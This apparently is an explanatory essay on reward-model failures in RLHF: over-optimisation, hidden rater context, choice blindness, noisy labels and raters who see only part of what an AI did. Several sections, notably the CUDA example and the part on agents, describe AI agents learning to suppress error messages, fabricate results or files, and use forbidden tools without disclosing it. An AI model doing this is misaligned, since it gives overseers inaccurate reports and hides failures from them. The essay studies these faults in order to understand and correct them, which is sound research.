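Errors in a reward model matter more as training continues. Training searches for outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong. Over-optimisation means continuing this search after higher scores stop indicating better outputs.

Suppose an AI writes several answers to a question about a medicine, and a reward model picks the one to show. One answer in a hundred invents a clinical trial with a striking result. The reward model ranks the honest answers perfectly but scores any answer with an invented trial above all of them. Suppose also that the honest answers have an average true value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that an answer with an invented trial has a true value of −3.

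| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one invents a trial | Average true value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.1 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.2 |
| 500 | 99% | −3.0 |

The chosen answer's score rises with every row, but its true value rises and then falls. The reward model usually picks the best honest answer from a few candidates, but when there are hundreds, it almost always picks one containing an invented trial. Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search by making high-scoring outputs more likely.

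*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this curve in 2023. They used a fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its choices. They then trained an AI to score well on one of these other models. As the AI drifted from its starting point, the fixed model's scores for its outputs first rose in proportion to the square root of the drift, then levelled off or fell.

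Aouad and colleagues worked out how this depends on the amount of preference data. They prove, for a simplified setting, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the starting model. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is well above log M, the extra drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

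By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40 percent. Those experiments also used a large reward model in place of people. More comparisons brought the smaller reward models' scores closer to the large model's, but would not have corrected any errors in the large model's scores.

Over-optimisation remains a problem for current methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it in RLHF, in DPO and in systems that select among finished outputs. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less each time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in training that rewards answers for meeting written criteria. In a test on medical questions, the score used for training kept rising to 72 percent, but the score that stood in for true quality peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps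 and then declined.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. Such a score still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The dangerous errors raise the scores of particular outputs that training can find, such as answers that cite invented trials.

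### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model can also go wrong when every rater chooses sensibly, because it pools the choices of people with different needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. In most datasets, this includes the rater's identity, income and stake, as well as facts that only the rater could see.

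Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their choices. Some students would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, but most don't qualify. Suppose the chatbot can give three answers, with the values below, and that students always choose the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Value to better-off students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Comparisons won |
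|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Essay advice and the Pell Grant | 4 | 20 | 7.2 | 60% |
| A link to a website | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0% |

The answer that mentions the grant has the highest average value. But essay advice alone beats that answer in 80 percent of comparisons and always beats the link, for an average win rate of 90 percent. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count, given unlimited data that cover all pairs equally. In this example, the chatbot would learn to leave out the grant.

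A better algorithm can't solve this with the same data, because the choices show which answer each student prefers but not by how much. If the grant information were worth 6 to low-income students instead of 20, every student would still make the same choices, but the average value of that answer would fall to 4.4 and essay advice alone would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

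Even when most raters prefer the answer with the highest average value, the pooled score can rank another answer first. Suppose 60 percent of raters value answers X, Y and Z at 10, 1 and 0, while the other 40 percent value them at 0, 2 and 1. X has the highest average, 6 against 1.4 for Y, and most raters prefer X to each of the others. But X wins only 60 percent of its comparisons, while Y wins 70 percent because every rater prefers it to Z, which no rater ranks first. The reward model therefore ranks Y first.

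Pooling works well when hidden context spreads out the value of every output in the same way, as random errors do. The ranking by Borda count then usually matches the ranking by average value. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also help by stopping a small group with extreme preferences from dominating. A shopkeeper who stands to gain 50 units from an answer has no more influence on a comparison than a runner who stands to lose 1.

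### Scores with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, is designed to reveal where hidden context matters. It gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

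where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, raters choose A 92 percent of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, they choose it only 64 percent of the time. Training finds the means and standard deviations that best explain the recorded choices, and a wide range suggests that an output's value depends on something the reward model can't see.

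The researchers tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured the proportion of variation in scores that came from the answers instead of from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two datasets without recording which standard applied to each pair, so the method had detected the conflict between the standards.

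The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. One test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1 percent of cases. A distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so in 13.4 percent of cases, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only 2 points lower.

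A wide range shows where raters' judgements conflict, but not why or who is right. If all raters share an error, such as trusting a confident tone, the range stays narrow and does not reveal it.

### Choice blindness and wrong labels

All these methods assume that a recorded choice is reliable evidence about the rater. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with a technique from psychology. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some choices, they had to explain why they preferred the answer they had picked. In four cases per person, the page presented the other answer as the one they had picked.

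Participants failed to point out 91 percent of the 200 swaps, in which they were shown a different answer from the one they had picked. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown a different answer that described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

In about a third of all swaps, the participant's explanation still matched the answer they had first picked, and it drew on the swapped answer in only 21 percent. Most of the other explanations were too vague to link to either answer. The result therefore doesn't show that 91 percent of the choices were arbitrary. The page also showed only one answer, while raters in ordinary work often see both. The result suggests that many raters aren't strongly committed to their choices, but it doesn't measure how many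 labels in real datasets are wrong.

Wu then examined how wrong labels affect a reward model. Starting with about 160,000 pairs from the Anthropic data, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them and trained a smaller and a larger reward model on each version. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by how much higher, on average, a model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one in test pairs with unswapped labels. The smaller model's gap halved when 16.3 percent of the training labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 32.6 percent were. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels wrong, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

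Accuracy holds up because random errors shrink a lead without reversing it. If raters choose answer A over B 73 percent of the time, swapping 30 percent of the labels at random reduces the recorded rate to about 59 percent and A's lead in reward from about 1 point to 0.4. A is still ahead, so the reward model's prediction still counts as correct in a test of accuracy.

Wrong labels did far more damage in pairs with close scores. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences, almost none of the signal remained, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest differences left most of it. Real mistakes probably fall more often on close pairs, where raters have less evidence to judge by, so a test with random swaps may make reward models look more robust than they are. But both of Wu's models were small, and larger ones may tolerate more errors.

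### Checking a reward model

Developers usually test a reward model on choices they held back from training. Wu's results show that accuracy on this test can barely change while the labels get much worse. The average lead is more sensitive, but a developer would need a reward model trained on clean labels to know how large it should be.

Rising scores don't show that a reward model works. Wu trained one on data with half of the labels swapped, which left no information about raters' preferences. Wu then used the model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The picked answers' scores rose with the number of candidates, but the answers were no better than ones picked at random.

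Altered pairs, like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, can expose a fault that the usual accuracy test misses, but only if someone has thought to test for it. Developers can also compare the reward model with an AI judge, but agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that either is right. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had two AI models judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources. The models agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human raters, which suggests that the models relied on similar features. AI judges can also be easy to sway. When Wu pressed 13 of them to reconsider a choice, the typical judge gave in about 91 percent of the time.

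To find the raters' own mistakes, a developer needs only a modest number of outputs whose quality is known, as it was in Wen and colleagues' study. If raters approved 41 of 100 wrong answers produced before training and 65 of 100 produced after it, the rise would be about three and a half times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Most of the effort goes into finding out which answers are wrong, especially when that takes several people per question and no time limit.

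## Raters who see only part of what the AI did

A rater may approve of a bad output because their judgement is poor, or because their judgement is sound but the evidence is misleading. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an example from 2017, when researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on the screen it looked like a grasp.

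Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF does when the rater sees only part of what the AI did or what followed from it, a condition they call partial observability. They then asked how far a developer could correct the result by modelling what the rater believed.

### Choosing by belief

Call everything that happens during a task a history, and write G(s) for the true value of history s. The rater doesn't see s, but only an observation o, such as a log file or a video. From this the rater forms a belief about what happened. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to history s after seeing o, and the observation is worth its expected value under that belief:

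$$(BG)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Suppose a rater reads a log and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the AI succeeded, which would be worth 10, and a 20 percent chance that it failed, which would be worth −5. The rater then values the log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, whether the AI actually succeeded or failed.

B is a matrix, or table, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. Each row adds up to 1. Multiplying B by the list of true values gives a new list, with the worth of every observation to the rater. The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with these expected values in place of true ones:

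$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')]}}$$

Ordinary training fits the Bradley-Terry model as if the rater had seen the whole history. It can recover score differences from the odds of each choice, but they are differences in how good the observations seemed. If each history always produces the same observation, O(s), then with unlimited data the learned score of a history is, up to a constant,

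$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (BG)(O(s))$$

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy (the AI's way of choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs, and write J for the average true value, which training should maximise. An AI trained this way produces whatever looks best to the rater. DPO leads to the same result because it fits the same choices.

In this account, the reward model makes no mistakes about the rater, so learned approval equals human approval and the only error is the difference between human approval and true value. The other assumptions are also generous, with a single rater whose values never change and whose random mistakes follow the formula exactly. Lang and colleagues point out that real raters are less orderly, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

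A rater can't always prevent the error by answering comparisons differently. In one of the paper's examples, no pattern of answers makes ordinary training select the best of an AI's three actions. The best action and a worse one produce results that look identical, but the best action sometimes produces a third, visibly different result instead. If the rater's answers favour the shared appearance, the AI takes the worse action, which always produces it. If they favour the third result, the AI takes the remaining action, which always leads to that result.

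### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can overestimate or underestimate a history. The two errors are

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

so at least one of them is always zero. Averaging each over the histories that a policy produces gives the policy's overestimation error and its underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two faults, and compare the trained policy with the truly best policy in both cases.

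A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the best policy but a lower true value. With overjustification, the rater is better informed about the AI's good work, but the AI does worse overall because of what it does to inform the rater.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviewed Emmons, one of the paper's authors, who illustrated both faults with childhood chores. Emmons's parents wanted a clean house, and Emmons wanted to go and play. Deceptive inflation would be sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification would be carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents could see the cleaning while they tried to watch television. The paper also gives the example of a doctoral student who has one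 hour a week with an adviser. If the student spends the whole hour describing last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

Neither definition refers to the AI's intentions. An AI that finds by trial and error that suppressing error messages earns better ratings shows deceptive inflation, even if it doesn't know what a rater is. The comparison with the best policy also keeps the definition from being too broad. Emmons gives the example of an AI that could have read a phone book aloud but didn't. The listener knows less as a result, but that isn't deception, because reading the phone book wasn't part of doing the task well.

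### Why at least one fault must occur

The paper's main theorem assumes that each history always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

The proof takes only a few steps. For any history, subtracting the underestimation error from the overestimation error gives G_obs − G, since one of the two errors is zero and the other is the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's histories gives

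$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower true value J than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger by the same amount, which requires a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. This is deceptive inflation if overestimation error and J_obs both rise, and overjustification if underestimation error and J both fall.

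Wen and colleagues' experiments fit this arithmetic: approval rose while correctness barely changed, and raters approved more wrong answers.

The theorem doesn't give the size of either fault, and a policy that looks better or worse than it is isn't necessarily bad. In one of the paper's examples, the trained AI picks an action that is better than it looks but not the best available. The best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so the rater gives it a low rating. In another example, the AI picks the best action, although the rater overrates it.

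### The silent log

Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI that installs software while a rater reads the log. The AI first installs graphics drivers, which always works, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. That installation may fail, and the AI can add an instruction to its command that discards any error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log.

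In the paper's numbers, working drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The rater also dislikes hidden failures, and we can set the extra cost of hiding one at 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the AI's three options have these true values:

- Stopping after the drivers is worth 1.
- Trying CUDA openly is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5.
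- Trying CUDA with errors suppressed is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

The best policy is therefore to try openly. But a log that confirms the drivers and then shows nothing more could mean that the AI stopped (a total of 1) or that it hid a failure (a total of −5). If the rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure, the expected total for this log is 1 − 6h. The table shows how good each option looks on average as h changes.

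| Option | True value | How it looks at 10% suspicion | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A rater with 10 or 50 percent suspicion trains the AI to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than it is, by 1.5 points at 50 percent suspicion. The AI learns to hide errors because an open failure has a value of −4, and the rater values a silent log more highly than that until suspicion reaches 5 in 6, or about 83 percent. If a hidden failure is r points worse than an open one, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). A rater who minded hidden failures more, with r at 5, would need only 50 percent suspicion to deter them.

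But more suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. Stopping is still worth 1, but trying openly is now worth −2.5 and trying with errors suppressed −3.4, so the AI should stop. A rater with 90 percent suspicion values stopping at −4.4, trying with errors suppressed at −2.9 and trying openly at −2.5. The AI therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows the rater that it isn't hiding one. This is overjustification, and the result is 3.5 points worse than stopping.

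A more trusting rater doesn't solve the problem either. At 10 percent suspicion, the rater estimates the value of stopping at 0.4 and of hiding at 1.5. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because a hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a better one if it succeeds. Filan suggested in the interview that overjustification is a downside of worrying about deception, and Emmons agreed.

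The rater's suspicion also affects which AI training produces. In the first case, a rater who is 50 percent suspicious trains an AI that always suppresses errors, after which every silent log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues prove that a rater who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would avoid the problem, since J_obs would then equal J. But raters give their judgements while the policy is still changing, so beliefs that are accurate during training may not be accurate for the final AI.

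### Trusting silence too much or too little

In a second example, the AI installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A failure always appears in the log, but a success appears only if the AI asks for a verbose log, which the rater finds tedious. Compared with stopping after Python, a success is worth 5 without the verbose log and 4 with it, and a failure is worth −1. With even odds of success, trying to install NumPy has a true value of 2 without the verbose log and 1.5 with it, while stopping has a true value of 0.

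Suppose the rater believes with probability d that a silent log means a quiet success, and so values the log at 5d. If d is 0.9, stopping appears to be worth 4.5, a quiet attempt 1.75 and a verbose one 1.5. The AI learns to skip installing NumPy and let the rater assume it's installed. If d is 0.1, those values become 0.5, −0.25 and 1.5, so the AI learns to produce the verbose log.

The AI switches from one fault to the other at 30 percent trust. It doesn't learn the quiet installation, which is the best policy, at any level of trust. Stopping always produces the silent log, while a quiet attempt produces it only half the time and otherwise fails visibly.

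Lang and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF on simulated versions of both examples, varying the rater's beliefs and the penalty for hidden failures or verbose logs. In the CUDA example, the AI's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four settings, where the theory predicted that the AI would skip NumPy but it used verbose logging.

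### Concealment by language-model agents

These simulations contain a handful of states and no language model, but agents built on language models, which carry out tasks in several steps and usually use software tools, do conceal failures. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 popular models as agents in situations where they couldn't do what the user had asked. Instead of reporting the problem, the agents typically guessed results, replaced unavailable sources with others, ran unfounded simulations, or made up files. Instructions in the prompt reduced this only a little. The tests examined finished models and don't establish that partly informed raters caused this behavior.

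*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives more direct evidence about training. Its agents did role-playing, web shopping and search tasks, and could take actions that helped them succeed but that the rater didn't see. Some models deceived the rater in the role-playing and shopping tasks even before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for task success then raised the deception rate to nearly 100 percent in all three tasks. In the search task, some agents also used forbidden tools without disclosing it.

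An alternative training method from the same paper brought deception close to 0 percent. In search and shopping, it also produced more successes within the rules than the strongest competing method. Invisible actions gave the agents a large advantage in these tasks, so the near-100 percent rates may not carry over to tasks where hiding actions helps little.

### Fitting values through the rater's beliefs

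The ordinary method goes wrong because it applies the rater's verdict to the history that occurred, when the rater was judging the histories that seemed likely. A developer who knows B can correct this. Training proceeds as before, except that to predict a choice, the learner first multiplies its current estimate of the values by B, which gives the value the rater places on each observation. It then adjusts its estimate of the underlying values until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

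Emmons gives the example of a faulty screen that swaps red and blue. If the rater keeps choosing an option that looks red but is really blue, ordinary training would learn that the rater likes blue, but a learner that knew about the screen would conclude that the rater likes red.

The same method works when the evidence is noisy. In one of the paper's examples, two results are worth −1 and 2, and the rater sees the wrong one a third of the time. The rater knows this, and considers the two results equally likely before looking. A sighting of the first result is therefore worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0, and a sighting of the second is worth 1. With β at 1, the rater picks the second sighting 73 percent of the time, so a learner that ignored the errors would infer a gap of 1 point between the results. A learner that accounts for them can work backwards from the two equations to the true gap of 3.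 In this example it can do so even without knowing which sightings the rater had, as long as it knows how often they are wrong.

### What the choices leave undetermined

Solving backwards requires enough different equations. Take the silent log in the CUDA example, and write x for the value of stopping after the drivers and y for the value of a hidden failure. A rater with 50 percent suspicion values the log at −2, so

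$$0.5x + 0.5y = -2$$

The true values, x = 1 and y = −5, satisfy this equation. So do x = −5 and y = 1, which would make a hidden failure better than stopping. Now suppose that a different log left the rater only 10 percent suspicious of the same failure, and that this log was worth 0.4. The second equation is

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.4$$

and only x = 1 and y = −5 satisfy both. Emmons explains the general principle in similar terms. Each verdict bundles several possible outcomes together, and the learner can unbundle them if the rater's beliefs mix the outcomes in different proportions. If the proportions are always the same, further verdicts repeat the same equation.

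Lang and colleagues state exactly what remains unknown. Suppose the learner has unlimited choices and a correct B. The values it could infer are then all those of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant c does not affect which policy is best. G' is a change to the values of histories that must meet two conditions. First, it must lie in the kernel of B (ker B), which means that its gains and losses average to zero under every belief the rater forms, so the rater would make the same choices with or without it. Second, it must be a possible set of values for histories. The paper assumes that the value of a history is the sum of the values of the states it passes through. The matrix Γ computes these sums, so G' must lie in its image (im Γ), which contains every set of totals that Γ can produce.

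The ambiguity is the overlap of the two. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the values of histories, apart from the constant. Otherwise, no amount of further feedback of the same kind can determine them.

**The NumPy example leaves no ambiguity about the values.** The silent log could mean a quiet success or a decision to stop after Python, so it gives one equation for two unknowns. Other logs supply the second equation, because the values of states add up. The rater sees logs of failed NumPy attempts, some with Python installed and some without, and can tell from each log what happened. The difference between their values is the value of having Python. Adding this to the value of doing nothing, which the rater can also recognise from the log, gives the value of stopping after Python. If that value is 0, a rater with 90 percent trust who values the silent log at 4.5 must value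 a quiet success at 4.5/0.9, or 5. A rater with 10 percent trust values the log at 0.5, and 0.5/0.1 is also 5. The learner finds the right value from either rater, although ordinary training goes wrong with both.

**The CUDA example remains ambiguous even if the developer models the rater's beliefs perfectly.** When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. Each is truly worth 11 in total, but the rater's choices would fit equally well if success were worth 15 with suppressed errors and 7 without them, because the average is still 11. An AI trained on these alternative values would expect 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5 from suppressing errors and 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.5 from working openly, so it would suppress errors.

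The correction can even do harm. Suppose an AI can take action A or B, each worth 0, or C, worth 1. The rater can't tell A from B and considers them equally likely. Ordinary training gives both a score of 0 and correctly selects C. A learner that models the rater's beliefs might instead assign 5 to A and −5 to B, which fits the rater's choices just as well, and the AI would then take A. Lang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a further principle for picking safe values among those that fit, or for acting cautiously when several do, but they don't supply one.

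Timing can sometimes resolve an ambiguity that a single observation can't. In another of the paper's examples, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. A short gap in the rater's view therefore suggests a different mixture of the two states than a longer gap does, which gives the learner two different equations.

### Four simulated tests

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of the installation examples. They chose settings in which ordinary training fails, and gave the belief-aware method the correct B. The extra penalty for a hidden failure or a verbose log was 1 in every version.

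| Task, chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Try openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Logs verbosely | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

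The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four settings. It failed in the first because the remaining ambiguity meant that the choices didn't determine the right answer. The second setting has the same kind of ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the method's success there to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

The researchers used a simulated rater instead of people and trained on its exact choice probabilities, as if they had asked it about each pair of histories an unlimited number of times. They repeated every run ten times with the same outcome. The experiment confirms that the correction can work when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether anyone could write down B for a real person.

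### Errors in the assumed beliefs

A developer would know B only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in it do limited damage when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ, then

$$\lVert \tilde{G} - G \rVert \le \rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q$$

where the double bars measure the overall size of a list of values. Q is a number that depends on B but not on ρ, so as the error in B shrinks to zero, the error in the inferred values does too. Q can be large, however, if the rater's beliefs after different observations are nearly the same.

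The two equations for the silent log show why. With suspicions of 50 and 10 percent, their true solution was 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. If the developer assumes 20 percent instead of 10, the solution becomes 2 and −6, an error of 1 point in each value. Now suppose the rater's true suspicions are 20 and 10 percent, so the two logs are worth −0.2 and 0.4. If the developer assumes 15 percent instead of 10, the solution is 2.2 and −9.8. The mistake about the rater's belief is half as large as before, but the value of a hidden failure is wrong by 4.8 points.

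More preference data doesn't remove this error. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a related result for limited data. In their setting the learner, rather than the rater, has to infer what happened from incomplete observations. Collecting more comparisons reduces the part of the error in the learned values that comes from having too few, but not the part that comes from the learner's mistaken model of hidden events. Such mistakes can also build up over a long history, unless later events and observations are random enough to erase the effect of earlier ones.

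A larger difficulty is that real people don't hold beliefs about every possible history. A task with ten steps and four possible states at each step has more than a million possible histories, and B needs a probability for each of them after every observation. No rater could supply these numbers, and they would differ between raters. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people in complex situations form beliefs about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the installation worked. Lang and Forré rebuild the theory on beliefs of that kind. A developer who lets raters see more of what happened also has less to model.

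## Telling a rater's mistakes from a rater's values

A developer who knows what a rater believed can infer the rater's values from their choices, but can't infer both the beliefs and the values from those choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Every correction therefore requires an assumption about the rater that can't be learned from their choices.

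### Three accounts of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B 73 percent of the time. Each row of this table explains the choices perfectly.

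| Account of the rater | Value of A compared with B | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point higher | Tends to pick the better answer (β = 1) |
| Anti-rational | 1 point lower | Tends to pick the worse answer (β = −1) |
| No values | The same | Picks A 73 percent of the time out of habit |

The first two accounts fit equally well because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on β multiplied by the score difference, and reversing the signs of both leaves the product at 1. But an AI should produce A if the first account is true and B if the second is, while the third gives it no goal.

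More data would not be enough to tell a rater's mistakes from the rater's values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and prove that every possible reward function still fits, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour anyway. An AI that acts on its best guess about the person's values therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

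### Why the simplest account doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work here. They measured an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Any full account of a person contains enough information to work out the person's behaviour, by running the planner on the values. So no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. But three useless accounts are hardly longer than that description:

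- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.
- The person has no values and simply behaves this way.

Each of the three accounts adds a line or two to the description of the behaviour, so all are about as simple as an account can be.

The true account probably has to contain more. In one well-known experiment, people offered different amounts for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to include the size of each such bias and identify which parts of the behaviour are biases at all. People disagree about that between cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a true account to measure.

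The problem of reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning an account into its opposite takes one short instruction, which reverses both the values and the planner. Even if the true account were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple. (This assumes a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.)

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting the complexity of the values alone favours the account in which the person has no values, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the account in which the person values whatever they do. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, and found that the useless accounts still did well.

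### What modest assumptions can do

People work out what others want every day, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour.

Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her action is the same in both cases. An observer could distinguish them by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's confidence, but only if the observer could tell which parts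 of her thinking referred to which.

Asking raters for their reasons is an unreliable way to learn what they were thinking. In Wu's study of choice blindness, most participants didn't notice when they were justifying an answer they hadn't picked.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for believable assumptions that would help tell a person's mistakes from their values. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because it is also true of someone who consistently seeks the worst result. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

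They tested these assumptions on simulated people who walked around small grids in which some squares were good and others bad. They used a neural network as the planner and fitted it together with the values of the squares. In one version, the network started as an imitation of a perfect planner, which built in the assumption that people are close to rational. An AI that used the values from this version earned 86.4 percent of the best possible reward on average, compared with 2.6 percent without that starting point.

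The version without the assumption nevertheless predicted behaviour better. On new grids, it predicted 72.4 percent of an error-free walker's moves, against 63.6 percent for the version that had learned useful values. Likewise, a reward model's accuracy on held-back choices doesn't establish that it has learned the rater's values.

The assumption that people are mostly sensible rules out the possibility that their values are reversed or that they have none. Ordinary RLHF makes this assumption by taking β to be positive. But the assumption doesn't identify particular mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If we assume only that the student makes random errors, we can't tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even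 later. Most of us choose the first explanation because we know that people tend to underestimate how long things take.

A rater who prefers a confident but wrong answer about a medicine may like confidence or may think the answer is correct. A mostly sensible rater could do either, so a developer needs a more specific assumption about how raters go wrong to correct the choice.

### Writing the error into the model

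One way to supply that assumption is to describe the error in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Their program calculates how likely many different combinations of values, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation are to produce the observed behaviour, and gives more weight to the combinations that explain it best.

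In one of their cases, a person walks past a closed noodle shop and then eats at a vegetarian café, although there was a shorter route to the café. The person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, but an observer who looked only at where they ate would conclude that they prefer the café.

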